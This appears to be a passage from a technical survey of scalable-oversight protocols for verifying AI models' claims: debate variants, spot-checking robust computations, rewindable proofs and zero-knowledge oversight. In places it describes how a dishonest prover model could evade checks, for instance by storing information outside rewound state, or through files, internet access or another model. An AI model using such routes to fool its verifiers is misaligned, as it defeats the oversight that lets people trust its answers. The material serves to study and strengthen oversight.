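Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and also judges that exactly one is false, which is consistent with its view that the whole claim is false. Suppose also that a person judges the subclaims directly, and the prover objects that 90% is too low for one of them. The prover gains 0.1 if that subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is zero. The estimator is safe as long as the prover is no better at locating the error.

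The same strategy also defeats some true arguments. Suppose a claim holds only if all of its 100 subclaims are true, and they are. A dishonest estimator can say the claim is false and give each subclaim a probability of 99%. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains very little by challenging any of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to use a **stable** argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims has ρ = 100. If a claim depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is only about 4. To make such a claim look false, the estimator must be off by at least 25 percentage points on some study, which is a large enough error for the prover to challenge.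 The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the gain from catching the estimator late outweighs any earlier losses.

An honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer all of the argument's subclaims correctly then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over a debate of d rounds. A prover that often gives wrong answers earns less, even if its arguments are unstable. Stability therefore affects how many true claims the protocol can accept, but accepting unstable arguments would be unsafe because the protocol can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

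The guarantee against false claims is weaker than in doubly-efficient debate. It holds on average over a distribution of questions rather than for every question, and the estimator must adapt to the particular prover. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This expression is 128 when q is 2 and about 10 billion when q is 10. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the right answers, so it can't be run in practice and training would have to find the estimator some other way.

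The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error in its definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined the project corrected the definition. It is still uncertain whether realistic arguments are stable. The UK AI Security Institute expects most computations to include at least one unstable step. For example, if a prover misinterprets the question at the start, adding supporting evidence will not correct the answer.

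### A cost that depends on the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent then works out how few errors it would take to overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive to errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with it.

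The table shows three arguments based on 99 published papers.

| The prover's argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Chance of picking a false one if the conclusion is wrong | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority must support the claim, and 66 do | 17 | at least 26% | 3.9 |
| A majority must support the claim, and 50 do | 1 | at least 2% | 50 |
| All must support the claim, and 99 do | 1 | at least 1% | 99 |

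In the first row, the opponent picks at random from the 66 papers that the prover counts as support. The conclusion can be wrong only if at least 17 of these papers (about 26%) are wrong.

For other kinds of argument, the opponent weights the subclaims so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the argument's **fractional block sensitivity** ρ, which is equivalent to the stability measure in prover-estimator debate. In the first row, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If errors have overturned the conclusion and the opponent picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, that subclaim is false with probability at least 1/ρ.

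Over d rounds, the opponent catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/64, so 293 repetitions catch a false claim with 99% probability, and a less sensitive argument needs fewer. The full argument, with 99 subclaims at each split, would have 970,299 claims at the lowest level.

Obfuscation does not protect the prover, because the opponent only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, not which of them are false. On every question, each side's best strategy is to follow the protocol honestly, whatever the other side does. An honest prover always wins if it can answer all the subclaims and find an argument of low sensitivity. But Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can influence what else the verifier learns by choosing which true claims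 to present.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only through queries. Suppose every split in an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, and every claim at the lowest level corresponds to a different question. Then, for any verifier, some of the answers can be changed so that the conclusion reverses but m queries reveal the change with probability at most m/ρ^d. To be right at least two thirds of the time, the verifier must make at least ρ^d/3 queries, or 22 in the example with ρ = 4 and three rounds.

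This limit includes the honest opponent's queries as well as the verifier's. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same claim with one human judgement, but only after the opponent had worked through all 970,299 claims at the lowest level.

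## Single-prover checks for computations that tolerate some wrong answers

Debate assumes that one of the two models is honest and the two are evenly matched. Chen and colleagues drop these assumptions in *How to Avoid Debate* and return to a single prover. Most of their protocols apply only to computations whose result stays the same if a few oracle answers are wrong, because no single-prover protocol can save queries on every computation.

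### Why some computations need every answer checked

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved this limit for oracles with random answers. To see why it holds, suppose a computation makes a million yes-or-no queries to an oracle whose answers are independent coin tosses, and outputs the sum of the answers modulo 2. The true sum is 0, but a dishonest prover claims it is 1. The prover picks one query at random, pretends the oracle gives the opposite answer to it, and otherwise follows the honest prover's program.

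The claim is true for the pretended oracle, so a verifier with completeness 1 accepts unless it asks the real oracle that one question. If it asks 1,000 questions, the probability that it asks that one is at most 1/1,000, so it accepts the false claim at least 99.9% of the time. To reject such claims two thirds of the time, it must ask at least two thirds of all the questions. Cryptography doesn't help, because the dishonest prover only runs the honest prover's program and never has to break a commitment.

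The rule that a contract passes only if all 2,000 of its clauses are clear has the same weakness, because one false answer can hide the only unclear clause.

### Robust computations

A computation is **ε-robust** if changing at most a fraction ε of its oracle answers never changes its output. Suppose the oracle answers whether each of 1,000 studies supports a claim, and the computation outputs whether more than half of them do. If 700 do, altering the output takes 200 changed answers, so the computation tolerates 199 and is 0.199-robust. If 501 do, changing one answer can alter the output.

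The definition needs more care when later questions depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues go through the computation in order. After each change, they recompute the next questions and take the oracle's true answers to those. Only answers that disagree with the oracle count towards ε. If the first answer decides which 999 questions follow, the computation may not be robust even when those 999 answers give a clear majority, because changing the first answer can lead to a different set of questions with the opposite majority.

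Suppose a prover writes down an answer to every question, and these answers lead to a false output. By robustness, more than a fraction ε of them must be false. A verifier that checks t randomly chosen questions against the oracle misses all the false answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. For ε = 0.3, the verifier needs 80 checks to bring this bound down to 2^-41, or about 1 in 2 trillion. The number of checks does not depend on the number of questions in the computation, but it grows in proportion to 1/ε.

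| Robustness ε | Spot checks for an error of 2^-41 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 80 |
| 10% | 270 |
| 1% | 2,828 |
| 0.1% | 28,405 |

Spot checks are not enough on their own. The prover must be unable to change its answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check. Without running the computation, the verifier must also make sure that the questions are the ones that arise in it and that the answers lead to the claimed output.

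### Protocols for a single prover

An **interactive proof of proximity** lets a verifier check a long list with a prover's help while reading only a few entries. The verifier accepts a list that satisfies a given condition, and usually rejects one that differs from every list satisfying it in more than a fraction ε of its entries. Here the list contains all the computation's questions with the oracle's answers, and the condition is that these answers lead to the claimed output.

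If the claim is false, robustness means that the true list is far from every list that satisfies the condition, so a verifier that could read the true list would almost certainly reject. The actual verifier cannot read it, so it must get the entries from the prover and check them. When the questions do not depend on earlier answers, Chen and colleagues do this as follows.

1. The two parties run the proof of proximity until the verifier has chosen the entries it wants to read.
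2. The prover sends these entries, each a question with its answer.
3. The verifier puts each question to the oracle and compares the answers.
4. The prover shows that the computation really asks these questions at these places, using the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.
5. The verifier completes the proof of proximity with the entries it received.

Entries that pass steps 3 and 4 almost certainly come from the true list. If the claim is false, the verifier almost certainly rejects entries from that list in step 5.

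Step 4 fails if later questions depend on earlier answers, because the computation that produces a question then uses the oracle too. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. They check the levels from last to first, with one proof of proximity for each. But each proof guarantees only that some list close to the true one leads to the questions the prover sent. Several close lists may lead to different questions, and the prover could choose among them after seeing which entries the verifier requests.

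To prevent this, the prover first sends a **checksum** for each level, a string that is different for any two lists close to the true one. If at most one entry can be wrong, the checksum can consist of the sum of the entries and the sum of each entry times its position. The list 3, 5, 2 has the checksum (10, 19). Raising the first entry by 1 gives (11, 20), and raising the last by 1 gives (11, 22). Two lists that each have at most one wrong entry differ in at most two places, and changing one or two entries always changes at least one of the sums. The prover must then show in every proof of proximity that its list matches the checksum, which leaves only one possible list. Allowing more wrong entries requires a longer checksum.

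A commitment makes the protocol much simpler. The prover puts the whole list in a Merkle tree and sends the root. It then uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the committed answers lead to the committed questions and to the claimed output. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries and asks the oracle those questions. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the spot checks miss all of them with probability at most e^-2, or about 14%. This version is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

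### One query to a low-degree oracle

The last protocol of Chen and colleagues does not need robustness, but it requires that the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial P over a large field and that the verifier can query P at any field element. The prover commits to a polynomial G, whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the questions, and a polynomial F, whose values at the same points are the answers. It proves that the computation with these questions and answers gives the claimed output. The verifier then draws a random field element u, has the prover open G(u) and F(u), and checks with one query that P(G(u)) = F(u).

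For example, let P(z) = z² modulo 101, and let the computation require P(2) and P(5), which are 4 and 25. The prover takes G(t) = 3t − 1, which is 2 at t = 1 and 5 at t = 2, so F(t) = (3t − 1)² = 9t² − 6t + 1. A prover falsely claiming 26 as the second answer might commit to 9t² − 5t, which is 4 at t = 1 and 26 at t = 2. This polynomial agrees with F only at t = 1. If the verifier draws u = 10, the prover has to open G(10) = 29 and 850, which is 42 modulo 101. The oracle returns 29² = 841, which is 33 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects.

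One query thus exposes even a single false answer. With a million questions, a P of degree 100 and a field of 2^128 elements, the two sides of the equation are polynomials of degree at most 10^8, so a false F passes this check with probability below 10^-30. But the query is a random field element, so a person cannot answer it. For a database, the verifier needs a trusted source for the value of the database's low-degree extension at that element.

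The table compares the four protocols for a computation with input length n that asks ℓ questions in d levels. D is the computation's depth, the length of its longest chain of steps. The entries omit constants and logarithmic factors and assume a fixed soundness error and short questions.

| Protocol | Oracle queries by the verifier | Verifier's time | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
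| Robust, questions independent of earlier answers | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D | any prover |
| Robust, d levels of questions | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD | any prover |
| Robust, with commitments | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant | provers with limited computing power |
| Low-degree oracle, with commitments | 1 | n | log n | provers with limited computing power |

The protocols without cryptography save few steps when ε is large, because the term εℓD is then large too. With a million questions, a depth of 20 and ε = 0.3, εℓD is 6 million. The verifier can reduce this term by running the protocol with a smaller ε, since a computation that tolerates 30% false answers also tolerates 0.02%. When ε is about 0.022%, εℓD and 1/ε are both about 4,500, so the verifier does much less work but asks the oracle thousands of questions instead of a few.

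### Restoring the prover to a saved state

A verifier that runs the model on its own machine can avoid this trade-off by saving the model's state and restoring it before each question. Guan and colleagues describe this method in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* and call it a **rewindable interactive proof**.

The soundness argument shows that a dishonest model can do no better than a prover who writes down the whole proof in advance. Let s(q) be the model's reply when the verifier restores a given saved state and asks q. The model starts from the same state every time and receives only q, so s(q) cannot depend on the verifier's other questions. The values s(q) therefore form a table that is fixed when the verifier saves the state. This also holds for a model that draws random numbers, provided the saved state includes its random seed.

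Any proof that a verifier checks by reading a few positions can be used in this way with no loss in soundness. For example, the twelve-query proof check needs 130 runs to bring the error below one in a million, the same number as with a written proof. With two separate provers, it needs about 1,620.

For robust computations, Guan and colleagues have the prover record the result of every step, including the oracle's answers, and encode this record with an error-correcting code. The verifier reads a few positions of the encoding and does three things:

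1. It checks that the encoding is close to that of a record in which every ordinary step is right and the output is the claimed one.
2. It picks random oracle questions and recovers each question and its recorded answer from the encoding, with the prover's help.
3. It puts these questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

If the claim is false, the first check misses a bad record with probability at most 1/12, and the recovery returns a wrong entry with probability at most 1/12. With (ln 6)/ε questions, or six for ε = 0.3, the spot checks miss every false answer with probability at most 1/6. The total error probability is at most 1/3, and the verifier can reduce it by restoring the model to its initial state and rerunning the protocol.

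The verifier has to read the description of the computation once. After that, its time for each check depends only on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation. The protocol uses no cryptography and is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

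Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a small classifier that receives only six non-zero pixels of an image and outputs whether it would predict a given digit. It is modelled on the judge in the debate experiment of Irving, Christiano and Amodei, and identifies the right digit from 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation queries the oracle on many random views of one image and outputs whether the oracle predicts a given digit for more than half of them.

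They used 50 images and between 2^8 (256) and 2^26 (about 67 million) views per image. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. Each run had a soundness error of at most 2^-40, with 2^-41 allotted to the spot checks. The table gives medians for some of the sizes.

| Views | Verifier's oracle queries | Time to count all votes directly | Verifier's time, as a multiple | Prover's time, as a multiple |
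|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2^16 | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46.2 | 117 |
| 2^22 | 76 | 953 µs | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 2^24 | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| 2^26 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 | 58.8 |

The verifier's median number of queries was between 74 and 80 at every size, which matches the calculation for spot checks. For the largest computation, the direct count needed 840,000 times as many queries. The verifier became faster than the direct count at about seven million views.

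This comparison of times puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because the classifier's answers were computed in advance and looking one up took only 0.23 nanoseconds. If a person took one second to give each answer, 2^16 answers would take 18 hours, and the verifier's 76 would take just over a minute.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the protocol is needed because, as Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could estimate a majority without a prover by sampling views. If at least 80% of the views vote the same way, a majority among 128 random views is wrong with probability below 2^-41. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, which the computations in the experiment did not do.

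In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues measured how much work rewinding saves the prover. The system Flock proves many evaluations of the hash function BLAKE3, an ordinary computation without an oracle, and uses a Merkle tree to commit the prover to its answers. Guan and colleagues took Flock's underlying proof and replaced these commitments with rewinding. Their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest instance.

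Part of this gain comes from a lower security level. A dishonest Flock prover can keep trying on its own machine until it finds a proof that passes, so Flock is designed for 128 bits of security. A rewindable prover gets one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it, so Guan and colleagues accept an error of about 2^-42 and use a smaller field. They also don't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, although with a large model each restoration means copying its state.

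### Whether human-judged tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that tasks judged by people should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes and a result that a few different answers would overturn doesn't mean much. This is a good reason to want robust tasks, but the verifier also has to know how robust a given task is, and it can't learn this from the description of the computation.

A computation whose output depends on its oracle cannot be robust for every possible set of answers. If we start from answers that give "yes" and change them one at a time into answers that give "no", some single change must flip the output. Robustness therefore depends on the actual answers, most of which the verifier never sees. Guan and colleagues could calculate ε for each image because they had all the votes, and they chose images whose smallest computation had a robustness of at least 1/8. If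 a user overestimates ε, the verifier may accept a false claim.

For a simple vote, the user doesn't need to assume anything about the margin in advance. The verifier can demand a proof that more than 80% of the recorded answers are "yes", and use spot checks to rule out that more than 30% of all recorded answers are false. More than half of the true answers must then be "yes". For more complicated computations, it may be hard to work out how many wrong answers would change the result.

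Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by adding redundancy, either by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Asking more people about each item does not help when the result depends on every item. Suppose five people read each of the 2,000 clauses, and the contract passes only if a majority finds every clause clear. Three false answers among the 10,000 can still hide an unclear clause. To find at least one of the three with 99% probability, the verifier would have to check about 7,850 answers, nearly four times the number of clauses. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a general method.

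### Systematic errors and imperfect predictions

The spot checks compare the prover's answers with the oracle's, not with the truth. Suppose 70% of a set of studies fail to support a claim, but people reliably misread a common statistical phrase and so count more than half of the studies as support. A prover that predicts this misreading passes every check, and the verifier accepts the wrong conclusion. Robustness protects against false answers in any pattern, but only if they affect at most a fraction ε of the questions.

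An honest prover can also fail. The protocols let it query the same oracle as the verifier, but a model that saves human time has to predict people's answers instead. If 99% of its predictions are right, it passes 80 spot checks without a mismatch only about 45% of the time. A verifier that makes 245 checks and tolerates up to 24 mismatches almost always accepts this honest prover, and accepts a prover with more than 30% false answers with probability below 2^-41.

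### Control over the model and a written computation

Rewinding works only if the model cannot carry information from one question to the next. Guan and colleagues stress that the soundness guarantee fails if a dishonest prover has storage that the verifier does not rewind. A model that can write to a file could record the first question, read it after the verifier restores its state, and adapt its next answer. Internet access or contact with another running model would let it do the same. A customer who reaches a model only through a company's servers cannot rule this out, since the company controls the saved states and the systems the model runs on.

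Every protocol in this section also requires the verifier to have a description of the computation that shows where each question to the oracle occurs. For the contract, someone must write down which questions decide whether a draft is good and how the answers combine. The first two protocols of Chen and colleagues also need this description to be short, while Guan and colleagues allow a long one that the verifier reads in advance. Neither group has a protocol for a task that nobody knows how to specify, and Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem.

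### Keeping the prover's evidence private

Spot checks can reveal information that the prover has good reason to keep secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes an AI-designed drug whose molecular structure is a trade secret. A prospective partner wants proof that the molecule binds to its target, and the oracle is a laboratory test. To check one result with the laboratory, the partner has to submit the molecule.

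A protocol is **zero-knowledge** if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Chiesa and colleagues prove that some computations with an oracle have no such protocol, even if the verifier may do as much work as the computation itself takes. Their proof uses a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. Each row stands for a possible molecule, each column for a test, and a 0 means the molecule passed that test. The prover claims that some row is all zeros, and the prover's secret is that row's label.

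With probability about 37%, the table has no such row. A dishonest prover can then pick a row at random, pretend that it is all zeros, and follow the honest prover's program. The verifier receives the same messages that an honest prover would send if that row really were all zeros. It can tell the two cases apart only by querying the row, which requires knowing the row's label. Any sound verifier must therefore usually learn the label from an honest prover, and the label reveals the whole secret.

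A second prover doesn't solve the problem. If both provers know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the verifier. If only one knows it, the other prover and the verifier together act as a single verifier, and the same proof applies.

Chiesa and colleagues avoid the limit by having the oracle sign its answers. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with a public key. The laboratory signs each result together with the question. The prover then shows, in zero knowledge, that it holds a complete record of the computation with a valid signature on every answer. The verifier never queries the oracle, so it does not see the molecule, and the computation need not be robust.

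The laboratory still sees every question, and the partner must trust it to sign only genuine results and to keep its key secret. Signatures also do not save the oracle any work. The prover needs a signed answer to every question in the computation, so a person acting as the oracle for 2,000 clauses has to judge and sign them all.
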